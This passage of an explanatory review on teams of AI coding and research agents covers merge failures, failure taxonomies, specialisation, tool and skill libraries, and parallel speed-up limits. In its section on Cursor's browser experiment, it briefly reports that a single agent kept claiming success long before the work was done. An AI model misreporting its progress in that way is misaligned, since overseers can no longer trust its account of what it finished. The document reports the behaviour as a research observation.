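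Most failures occurred when the agents' work had to be combined. In 87 per cent of the structured team's failures, no tests could run because the submitted changes did not apply or the program would not load. The figure for two equal agents was 72 per cent. A lead can resolve conflicts, but if it makes a mistake while combining the code, both features fail.

The equal agents produced changes that merged cleanly in only 13 per cent of tasks, and they submitted identical code in 32 per cent. The pairs still completed 51 per cent of tasks, so in many cases without a clean merge, at least one agent must already have combined the features correctly. The report describes identical code as a failure where both agents end up with one feature and lose the other, but that can't be the whole explanation. The scoring may also have missed some successes, because after a conflict it counted only the first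 agent's version, even if the second agent had the complete one.

Agents also need clear instructions about combining their work. Zhu describes an early trial in which two agents finished every item on their task list and fetched each other's code, but neither merged it, and both features failed. Zhu then changed the instructions to require merging. On the next attempt at the same task, the merged code passed 33 of 34 tests.

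### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri and Pan (2025) and their colleagues studied failures in a wider range of teams. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they analysed 150 records of agents at work to develop a list of failures, then built a collection of more than 1,600 labelled records from seven popular frameworks. The list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- System design (44 per cent of failures): agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation's history, or don't know when to stop.
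- Misalignment between agents (32 per cent): agents restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift from the task, withhold information, ignore one another's input, or act against their own reasoning.
- Verification (24 per cent): agents stop too early, check the result incompletely or not at all, or check it wrongly.

In one example from Cemri and Pan, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent can read the login instructions, which specify the required username format. The supervisor provides a username in the wrong format, and the login fails. One message about the format would have prevented the failure, but the phone agent doesn't explain the problem and the supervisor doesn't ask. Further attempts also fail, and the task fails as a result. Cemri and Pan classify this as withholding information.

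This kind of failure made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Repeated steps (16 per cent), actions that contradicted the agent's reasoning (13 per cent) and not knowing when to stop (12 per cent) were far more common, and a single agent can fail in all these ways too. The study did not compare teams with single agents, so it can't show how many of the failures come from working as a team.

How the agents were organised affected their success. Cemri and Pan changed the workflow of ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company, so that the agent in the senior role had the final say. ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4 per cent, even though the model stayed the same.

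The study's percentages apply to the models and frameworks of 2025. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 20 failure modes in more than 2,500 attempts. The agents represented different people or organisations and held private documents. Agents often contacted a colleague only if the task said that the colleague had the missing document. One agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although it could easily have asked the agent that had it.

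No agent in any of the attempts went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. An orchestrator could check the source and discover that a director's name is outdated, but these results suggest it won't unless told to.

### What better models have not fixed

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests the drawbacks of dividing work more directly. Its tasks resemble those in *CooperBench*, but the agents may not know that they have a partner.

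In some tasks, both agents must change the same code. For example, if one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization and another wants the option of descending order, both agents rewrite the same line. In other tasks, the agents write separate parts that must work together. One agent might write a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

The table shows the success rates of Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 competing and 35 complementary tasks. Costs are relative to one agent that knows both requirements.

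| Arrangement | Competing: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates to two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two agents in parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
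| The same, but each also knows the other's requirement | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

The 16 per cent partly reflects how Mediratta and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a competing task only if its two separate reference solutions could not simply be merged. The differences between coordination methods are more informative. Starting the second agent from the first one's finished code more than tripled the success rate on these tasks, at almost the same cost. Six combinations of other models and software showed the same pattern.

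Opus 4.8 made some of the earlier models' mistakes less often. In 88 per cent of conversations about competing tasks, the agents discussed the piece of code they both needed to change, and they often tried to keep their agreements. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work, so they left about a third of the messages unread. They read only 21 to 23 per cent before their first edit.

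Access to tests helped much more when one agent did all the work. On competing tasks, the single agent's success rate rose from 62 to 98 per cent when it could run the tests. When two agents worked in parallel and each could run the tests for its own part, the rate rose only from 16 to 38 per cent. When parallel agents without tests failed, each half often worked on its own, but no combination of the halves worked.

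Some of the loss comes from information that one agent has and the other lacks. *The Specification Gap* (2026) separates this from the difficulty of coordination by having two agents write parts of the same Python class. In its experiments, missing information accounted for 11 to 15 percentage points of the gap between one agent and two, and coordination for 16 to 20. An agent with the full specification could merge the parts and match the single agent. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the researchers deliberately gave the two agents different design preferences.

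But more context doesn't always help. When Mediratta and colleagues showed the second agent a history of its predecessor's edits, it overwrote those edits in 30 per cent of handovers, up from 15 per cent. The agents often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task. Yan's first principle therefore needs a qualification, because agents must be given the reasons for earlier edits as well as the edits themselves.

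Warnings also have to arrive before the work starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes scripted simulations in which *n* agents rewrote the same file at once, causing *n* − 1 merge conflicts, or 31 for 32 agents. A system that warned agents about conflicts did no better than no coordination, because its warnings came after the edits. A planner that scheduled the edits in advance prevented all the conflicts.

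Assigning tasks in advance also prevents duplicate work. In *Before the Pull Request* (2026), giving agents a shared record of tasks and temporary claims on them cut the share of completed work that duplicated another agent's from 78 per cent to zero. However, changes to different lines can merge cleanly and still break the program in combination (*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, 2026).

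Better models make fewer coding errors and seem to send more relevant messages, but they can still fail when they make connected decisions at the same time. GPT-5.5 agents that could coordinate only through messages completed 26 per cent of a small set of CooperBench tasks. GPT-5 completed about the same share, 28 per cent, in January, but on the full set and with different software. GPT-5.5 pairs with a shared repository completed about half.

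The most reliable remedies are to let one agent see all the requirements before work begins, or to have agents take turns. But an agent that has to read every requirement becomes a bottleneck as the team grows, and agents that take turns save no time.

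## Does giving each agent a speciality help?

In most of the coding experiments above, the agents on a team were copies of one model with the same tools. Many teams instead give each agent a speciality, in the hope that a specialist will do its part better than a generalist would. This can mean five different things. Suppose one agent in the team that compiles the list of directors does nothing but check names:

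- Role: its instructions begin "You are an expert in corporate governance".
- Tools: it can search company filings but can't run code or send email.
- Context: it sees only a name and the company's latest filing.
- Model: it runs on a different model from the agents that found the names.
- Training: its developers have trained its model on thousands of filings.

Developers often combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

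### A role in the prompt

Giving an agent a role takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it makes the agent more accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 role descriptions on six models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was 71.6 per cent without a role, 68.0 per cent with a very short description of an expert and 66.3 per cent with a long one.

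In one example, the small model Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36, since only one of the 36 outcomes adds up to less than 3. When given the role of a mathematician, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3.

Roles did help where the form of the answer matters. With a "safety monitor" role, models refused 70.9 per cent of manipulative requests on one test, up from 53.2 per cent. Expert roles raised ratings for extracting information by 0.65 points on a ten-point scale but lowered ratings for coding by the same amount. Two of the models, which had been trained on a reasoning model's outputs, improved at reasoning and coding with any role, even an irrelevant one, so the extra text seems to have helped them rather than the expertise.

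*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found much the same with 38 expert roles and 1,140 open-ended questions. The roles made answers more structured and professional but less readable and less direct, and overall quality hardly changed.

These results are about naming a role, which gives the model no new information, so they may not apply to instructions that explain how to do the job. Anthropic also recommends separate agents when instructions conflict, for example when a customer support agent has to be patient and a code reviewer has to be critical. That is plausible, since roles clearly affect tone, but Anthropic gives no measurements.

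### A shorter list of tools

Before an agent can use a tool, the harness normally puts the tool's name, description and list of inputs into the context window. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the definitions of 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks anything. A long list also gives the model more chances to confuse similar tools, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

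In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 per cent as the list of tools grew. With 180 tools, Qwen3-Max took more than 200 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its inputs.

A single agent can also keep its tool list short by starting with one search tool and loading the definitions of other tools when it needs them. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points mostly because it made fewer errors to begin with. Tool search removed 49 per cent of Opus 4's errors and 42 per cent of Opus 4.5's.

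It is hard to say how many tools are too many. Anthropic's guide from January 2026 says trouble is likely from about 15 to 20 tools, while the company's documentation for tool search puts the limit at 30 to 50. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 did about equally well with 10 tools and with 128. In *InData* (2025), large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the ones they needed, but the small model xLAM-1B improved from 11.1 to 42.8 per cent on easy questions when it was given only the tools it needed.

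A short tool list can also leave out a tool the agent needs. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test with more than 300 tools, many of which depend on one another. To send a message, for instance, an agent may first have to look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. Irrelevant tools clearly hurt the performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but not Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.

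| Tools the agent could see | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| The 30 most similar to the request | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| The 60 most similar to the request | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Those it found by searching as it worked | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Tool search improved Opus 4's results in Anthropic's tests but worsened them here. One likely reason is that a request to send a message doesn't mention contact blocks, so a search based on the request won't find the tool for removing a block. A specialist with a fixed set of tools has the same problem whenever a task turns out to need a tool outside its speciality.

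### A context with only the relevant material

A clean context helps because irrelevant material makes the useful parts harder to pick out. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that having a search return 100 documents instead of 10 made it almost certain that the relevant ones were included. But the model used ten times as many tokens, and its accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points.

Instead of using a subagent to keep such material out of the main context, a single agent can write a program that filters it. Anthropic gives the example of finding out which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. If the agent looks up each person's expenses in turn, more than 2,000 items end up in its context. A program that adds up the expenses and compares them with the budgets returns only the names of the two or three who overspent.

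Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* applies the same method to web pages. On two search benchmarks, filtering improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by 11 per cent on average and used 24 per cent fewer input tokens.

A program can filter expenses because the rule is simple, but a subagent is more useful for finding the passages that matter in a long contract, because that requires reading. But a team of agents is not always worth the expense. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a single agent wrote reports about three times faster than a team and at about half the cost. Engineers preferred the single agent's report in one of two scenarios and the team's in the other.

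### One model consulting another

Different models make different mistakes and have different prices, which are good reasons to combine them. In most such teams, a strong model leads and gives simpler work to cheaper ones. Yan describes how Cognition tried the reverse. Its own fast coding model, SWE-1.5, did the work and could consult Claude Sonnet 4.5, its "smart friend", when a situation seemed tricky.

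This was cheap and fast, but SWE-1.5 was not good enough at judging when to ask for help or what to ask. A model needs some understanding of a problem to notice that the problem is too hard for it. For example, a model that doesn't recognize why combining two versions of a file is risky has no reason to ask about it.

Suppose a weak model can complete 70 of 100 tasks alone, and advice would let it complete 20 of the other 30. If it requests advice on exactly those 30 tasks, it completes 90 in total. If it requests advice on 30 tasks chosen at random, only about 9 of them are tasks it would have failed, and advice lets it complete 6 of those, for a total of 76. Requesting advice on every task would also bring the total to 90, but would take 100 consultations instead of 30.

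Models seem closer to the random case than one would like. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), they called tools 0.93 times on average for simple questions, and only 0.05 to 0.15 times more for complex ones. Calling a tool isn't the same as consulting a stronger model, but both require the model to judge whether it needs help.

Yan suggests requiring the weaker model to consult the adviser at least once per task, or always in certain situations, such as merge conflicts. Cognition also found that the weaker model should pass on its whole history and ask broad questions like "what should I do?", because it may not know which details matter. If the weaker model has missed an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file rather than guess what the file contains.

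Consultation worked better between strong models. Cognition has used Claude and GPT together in its product, and Yan reports gains in the most difficult cases but gives no figures. With strong models, the main question is which one is better at the subtask, since some are better at debugging and others at writing tests or interpreting images.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) is more optimistic about weaker models. It recommends letting Sonnet or Haiku do the work and consult Opus when they get stuck. Adding an Opus adviser raised Sonnet 4.6's score on a set of programming tasks from 72.1 to 74.8 per cent and lowered the cost per task from $1.09 to $0.96, according to Anthropic's figures as repeated in BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Advisor Strategy Boosts Sonnet Scores by 2.7%*.

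On BrowseComp, the same adviser raised Haiku's score from 19.7 to 41.2 per cent. So even a fairly weak model can gain a lot, perhaps because a failed search is easier to notice than a subtle flaw in code.

### Training for one job

A company can also train a small model for one job and hope that it matches a large general model at a lower price. Yan reports that SWE-1.6, the successor to SWE-1.5, performs as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench. But it still wasn't as good as Cognition wanted at working with an adviser, a related skill that the benchmark doesn't measure.

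A small trained model can also assist a large one. The newsletter Daily Dose of Data Science describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to write advice for much larger models. With this advice, GPT-5's score on a tax-filing test rose from 31.2 to 53.6 per cent. On software tasks, Gemini 3 Pro needed 26.3 steps instead of 31.7 and succeeded just as often.

There is little public evidence on the full cost of trained specialists. That cost includes training as well as the price per token, and the savings have to cover the training before a better general model arrives. If training costs $20,000 and saves 50 cents per task (both figures are invented), the company breaks even after 40,000 tasks. A busy customer service desk may handle that many in a few weeks, but a small firm might never reach that number.

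### One agent with many skills

The main alternative to a team of specialists is one general agent that loads skills when it needs them. In Anthropic's format, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes programs, templates or reference material. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full instructions if the skill seems relevant. The same agent can therefore work on both taxes and contracts, using a different skill for each.

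*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and 11.6 in software engineering, where models probably already know most of the procedures. The open model GLM 5.1 completed 58.4 per cent of the tasks with skills, while the stronger GPT-5.5 completed 51.5 per cent without them.

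These gains are probably larger than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The quality of the skills also matters. When three of the combinations had to write their own skills first, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills.

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, compared skills directly with specialised systems. They took four published data-analysis workflows that divide the work among specialised stages or roles, and turned each into a skill for a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the datasets for each kind of task.

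| Task | Workflow | One agent | One agent with skill | Time: workflow, skill | Cost: workflow, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method to estimate a cause's effect | 79.2 | 82.9 | 95.5 | 2.1 min, 0.9 min | $0.17, $0.21 |
| Finding causal links in data | 65.3 | 72.5 | 80.7 | 32.5 min, 3.1 min | $3.01, $2.50 |
| Designing inputs for a predictive model | 73.3 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 630 min, 35.6 min | $13.63, $4.26 |
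| Writing database queries | 68.5 | 59.6 | 67.1 | 6.0 min, 1.7 min | $0.72, $0.45 |

The agent with a skill was faster than the workflow on all four tasks and scored higher on three. But on those three, the agent matched or beat the workflow even without the skill, so much of the specialised structure was unnecessary. The workflow scored slightly higher only on database queries, where the agent needed the skill to come close.

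Xu and colleagues also separated the tools and background knowledge in each skill from its fixed sequence of steps. On one set of questions, adding the fixed steps helped the agent choose the expected statistical method but made its numerical estimates worse. Fixed steps help when a job has one right method, but when several methods lead to a good answer, the steps can keep the agent from finding a better one. Specialists that must always follow the same procedure have the same weakness.

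### When the library gets too large

An agent with many skills has to choose among them, much as an orchestrator has to choose among specialists. Li, who replaced small teams with single agents, also tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose from libraries of up to 200 skills. The results fit the formula

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (*N*/κ)ᵞ),

where *N* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library and κ is the size at which accuracy has fallen by half. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 92 and γ is 1.72. This gives an accuracy of about 90 per cent with 20 skills, 72 per cent with 50 and 20 per cent with 200.

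Similar skills caused much of the decline. Both models always chose correctly from 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 per cent when the 20 were ten pairs of similar skills. The library of 200 had 40 categories of five skills, so a model that always found the right category and then guessed would also score 20 per cent. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a search program's top result was a relevant skill 84 per cent of the time among 100 random skills, but only 60 per cent among 20 similar ones.

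Newer models have a different problem. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents the skills they needed for SkillsBench tasks, along with up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The table shows averages for GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Irrelevant skills | Needed skills opened | Tasks solved | Tokens per attempt | Tasks solved if a separate call chooses first |
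|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 51.6% | 498,000 | 54.9% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 49.4% | 632,000 | 54.9% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | 51.6% |

The agents rarely opened the wrong skill. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, they opened no skills in about half the attempts. Yet when the same models only had to choose skills from the full library, without doing the task, they picked out 73.9 per cent of the needed ones. They could recognise the right skills but often didn't look for them while doing the task.

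In the last column, a separate model call chooses up to five skills, and the agent sees only those. This restores most of the lost accuracy while using about a quarter of the tokens. The call is a small example of useful specialisation, because it has a single job and its own context.

Loading every skill in full can be worse than loading none. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent completed 28.1 per cent of its tasks without skills, 11.4 per cent with the text of all 50 skills in its context, and 28.3 per cent with only the five most relevant.

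### What new models change

As general models improve, the case weakens for specialists that make up for a model's limits. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. With a weaker model, the pair did slightly better but cost 43 per cent more. With Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent completed 78.7 per cent of tasks and the pair 78.8 per cent, but the single agent cost less. Newer models also handle long lists of tools better. When Liu and colleagues added 1,000 irrelevant skills, Opus 4.6 opened far fewer of the skills it needed, but its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 per cent.

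Better models still lack knowledge that was never in their training data, such as how a particular company approves refunds. Even GPT-5.5 gained 16 to 20 points from the skills in SkillsBench. This is a reason to write the knowledge down, but not to give each agent a speciality, because a general agent can read it just as well.

Some specialised systems have beaten general agents by wide margins. In *ST-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 11.0 out of 100 on scientific data analysis as a single agent, and nine of ten trained team workflows scored higher, up to 32.0. But the best teams won mainly by producing usable numbers more often. When they and the single agent did produce usable numbers, they met a similar share of the targets, so better checks on the single agent's output might close much of the gap.

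In *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (2026), removing the specialists from a system that designs its own teams lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 57.4 per cent. It also raised the cost from $0.88 to $2.26, because the system formed larger teams of generalists to compensate. The result therefore doesn't show how one good generalist would have done.

Specialists have their clearest advantage on jobs that recur in the same form. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) tested a pipeline built only to write agents that carry out set procedures. The pipeline used about 55,000 tokens for each agent it wrote, while the general coding tools Cline and Roo used more than a million. Its agents followed the required process only slightly more closely than Cline's (54.7 per cent compared with 51.6), so the main benefit was the reduction in tokens.

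## How much faster is a large group working in parallel?

A team of agents can finish a task sooner than a single agent by working on several parts at once. But some of the work, such as planning and merging, can't be divided, and it limits the speed of even a very large team.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a single agent spends 300 minutes searching for the directors of sixty companies and 75 minutes planning the search, merging the results and settling inconsistencies, for a total of 375 minutes. Several agents can share the search, which is 80 per cent of the work. Five agents can search in 60 minutes and finish the whole task in 135, which is 2.8 times as fast. A hundred agents could cut the search to 3 minutes, but the other 75 minutes would remain, so they would be only 4.8 times as fast as one agent. For the same reason, no number of agents could be more than five times as fast.

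Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If *p* is the divisible share of the work and *n* the number of agents, the speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

| Divisible share of the work | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The formula also gives the share of work that must be divisible to reach a given speed-up. Anthropic's reduction of up to 90 per cent in research time is a speed-up of up to tenfold. A tenfold speed-up requires at least 90 per cent of the work to be divisible, if the total amount of work stays the same.

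Anything that makes the whole team wait lowers the limit on the speed-up. Suppose the agents have to ask the user whether to count directors who have just resigned, and the user takes an hour to reply. A single agent then needs 435 minutes and a hundred agents need 138, so the speed-up falls from 4.8 to 3.2. A full round of tests after the last change has the same effect.

Merging can do more harm, because it often takes longer as the team grows. Even in the two-agent teams of the CooperBench follow-up, it took up about half of the lead's time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this overhead by multiplying *n* by an efficiency factor below 1, but another agent always helps a little if that factor is constant. Suppose instead that each agent's results take an extra 3 minutes to merge. Ten agents then finish the list in 135 minutes, but a hundred take 378 minutes, the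 same as one agent.

Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size. A hundred agents could search 6,000 companies in the 300 minutes that one agent needs to search sixty. If planning and merging still took only 75 minutes, the team would finish the job 80 times as fast as a single agent. Large groups therefore make the most sense for very large projects, as long as planning and merging don't grow at the same rate as the project.

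### The critical path

The formula assumes agents can do the divisible work in any order, but in software one part often has to be finished before another can start. Suppose a program has a settings file that takes 10 minutes to write, database code that takes 20, web pages that take 15 and a start-up file that takes 5. The database code and the pages need the settings file, and the start-up file needs everything else. One agent needs 50 minutes. Two agents can write the database code and the pages at the same time, but they still need 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 minutes.

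This longest chain of steps, each waiting for the one before, is called the critical path. A third agent would have nothing to do here. Writing the pages faster wouldn't help either, because that step isn't on the critical path.

### What small teams achieve

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of real teams with the predictions of Amdahl's law. Teams of one to five agents worked on small programming projects with 20 parts each. In the most divisible projects, 18 parts were independent. In the mixed ones, 10 parts formed a chain, and in the most serial ones, 16 parts depended on one another. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

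As the law predicts, the most divisible projects gained the most. Their typical speed-up was about 2.2, while the law would allow 3.6 for five agents. Across all projects, the median speed-up was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the parts in advance. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. These teams overwrote one another's files, started parts before the code they needed existed, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. They had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts.

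One disadvantage of assigning parts in advance was that the other agents had to wait longer for a slow one. It also didn't make teams efficient on the serial projects, where they used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent for an average speed-up of 1.13.

Other experiments show that the result depends on how speed is measured. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), parallel agents took 13 per cent longer overall, ranging from 21 per cent faster on a noughts-and-crosses game to 39 per cent slower on a program that visualises algorithms. They also wrote 82 to 189 per cent more code, so they were faster per character on five of the six tasks, but that matters little to someone who wants one working program.

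*Claim Plane* (2026) tested pairs of coding tasks and estimated a critical path of 134 seconds for agents working in parallel, compared with 181 seconds for doing one task after the other. The parallel agents were the least reliable when their tasks conflicted. Another system checked for possible conflicts before any agent could write, and it made the agents take turns in 87 of 90 runs. It took 188 seconds, slightly longer than doing the tasks one after the other without checking.

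### Dividing code by its dependencies

Better planning can find more of the work that is safe to do in parallel. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, built a system called Co-Coder that maps which files of a planned program need which others. It then looks for a division of the files, *P*, that makes the following sum small:

*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + α*C*(*P*).

*W* is the length of the critical path, including the time files spend waiting for the same agent. *C* is the sum of the connections between files assigned to different agents, and α is the weight given to *C*. Using one agent for every file makes *C* zero but *W* long, while using a separate agent for each file shortens *W* but increases *C*.

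Co-Coder gives each file that many others depend on, such as a list of shared settings, its own agent. It assigns the files that depend on many others to a single agent that brings the program together. It groups the rest so that closely connected files stay with one agent. Agents can start a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready, without waiting for every other agent to finish a stage.

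The table gives averages for 18 Python projects, all with the small model GPT-5 mini. The times exclude testing.

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Time | Speed-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 46 min | 1.00 | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 min | 1.56 | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 16.3% | 11 min | 4.05 | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 min | 2.10 | $0.67 |

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents, cites the 2.10-fold speed-up as a benefit of finding dependencies. But parallel work probably explains only part of the speed-up. Co-Coder cost 35 per cent less than the single agent, which suggests that it also did less work in total. If time falls in proportion to cost, doing less work accounts for a factor of about 1.5 and parallel work for about 1.4.

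The Claude Code team was the fastest partly because it often stopped early. On one project it stopped after about two minutes, having spent 2 cents and passed none of the tests. Even Co-Coder's programs failed about two-thirds of the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how long any of the systems would need to produce a finished program. Co-Coder also works no faster than a single agent when almost every file depends on every other, because it then puts them all in one group.

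### Training an orchestrator to save time

Most orchestrators divide work by following instructions in a prompt. The Chinese company Moonshot instead trained its model Kimi K2.5 to divide work using reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, found no other company that had publicly documented training an orchestrator this way. K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 over 4,000.

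Rewarding only the final answer might lead the orchestrator to do everything itself, and rewarding it for starting subagents might lead it to start useless ones. Moonshot therefore also counts critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and its three subagents take 5, 8 and 20, 22 of the 35 total steps are critical. Splitting the 20-step job evenly between two subagents would lower the critical count to 12, but adding a subagent with nothing useful to do wouldn't lower it.

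Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that the swarm needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent on searches that cover many items. The announcement of Kimi K2.5 reports an 80 per cent reduction in running time (a fivefold speed-up) in internal tests. These are the company's own figures for work that suits its system.

In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues found that K2.5 kept more subagents busy at once than any other model they tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly less parallel work. They concluded that time savings depend on avoiding needless waiting and repeated work, not on how many subagents run at once.

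### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor published an experiment in which hundreds of agents built a web browser in about a week. Wilson Lin, who ran it, had first tried a single agent with Claude Opus 4.5. It lost track of the work and kept reporting success long before the browser was finished. Lin then wanted to know whether ten times the computation could produce ten times the useful work.

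The first team in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* consisted of equal agents that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and some stopped working while still holding it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Under Amdahl's law, this would be expected if only 53 to 70 per cent of the work could be split among agents.

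Lin replaced the lock with a rule that an agent's edit would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

The next version gave the agents separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Using GPT-5.2, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

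Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains what still slowed the work. One version had to wait for its slowest worker. Another sent every change through an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the work of hundreds of others and soon became a bottleneck. The final design had neither an integrator nor a judge. Each worker reported to the planner that had created its task, and the planner could create new tasks without waiting for the other workers.

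Requiring every change to be fully correct also nearly halted the system. A single typing error could stop everyone, and many agents then tried to fix it at once. Lin decided to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggested that an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release. Moving some of the checking to the end made the parallel work faster, but that checking delays the finished product.

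Much of the remaining time went on compiling the code into a program that can run. Hundreds of agents compiled at once on the same machine, and its disk couldn't keep up. In a later run, the browser was split into self-contained packages, so agents spent far less time waiting for the compiler and got several times as much done.

Lin reports that the agents used trillions of tokens but gives no price. At an assumed 20 cents per million tokens, each trillion would cost $200,000.

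Outsiders were sceptical at first because the project was failing its own automatic checks and had no instructions for building the browser. After Cursor added instructions, Willison got the browser to run (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison, 2026). Pages were legible and mostly correct, with some obvious glitches, such as a huge plus sign next to Google's search button. Willison was impressed but did not expect the browser to compete with Chrome soon. Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle also said he “wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today” (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman, 2026).

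Lin also acknowledges that an early version's design could not grow into a full browser, and that the agents used some existing software libraries although the browser was supposed to be built from scratch. The experiment shows that hundreds of agents can keep making progress on one codebase for a week. It does not show how much faster they were than a single agent, because no single agent built a comparable browser.

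### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no orchestrator and no way to message each other. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that an agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task.

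Cursor's locks had failed with a team of about the same size. One likely reason for the difference is that Cursor's agents all had to change the same file, whereas Carlini's agents each created their own.

At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But the next step, compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was effectively one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

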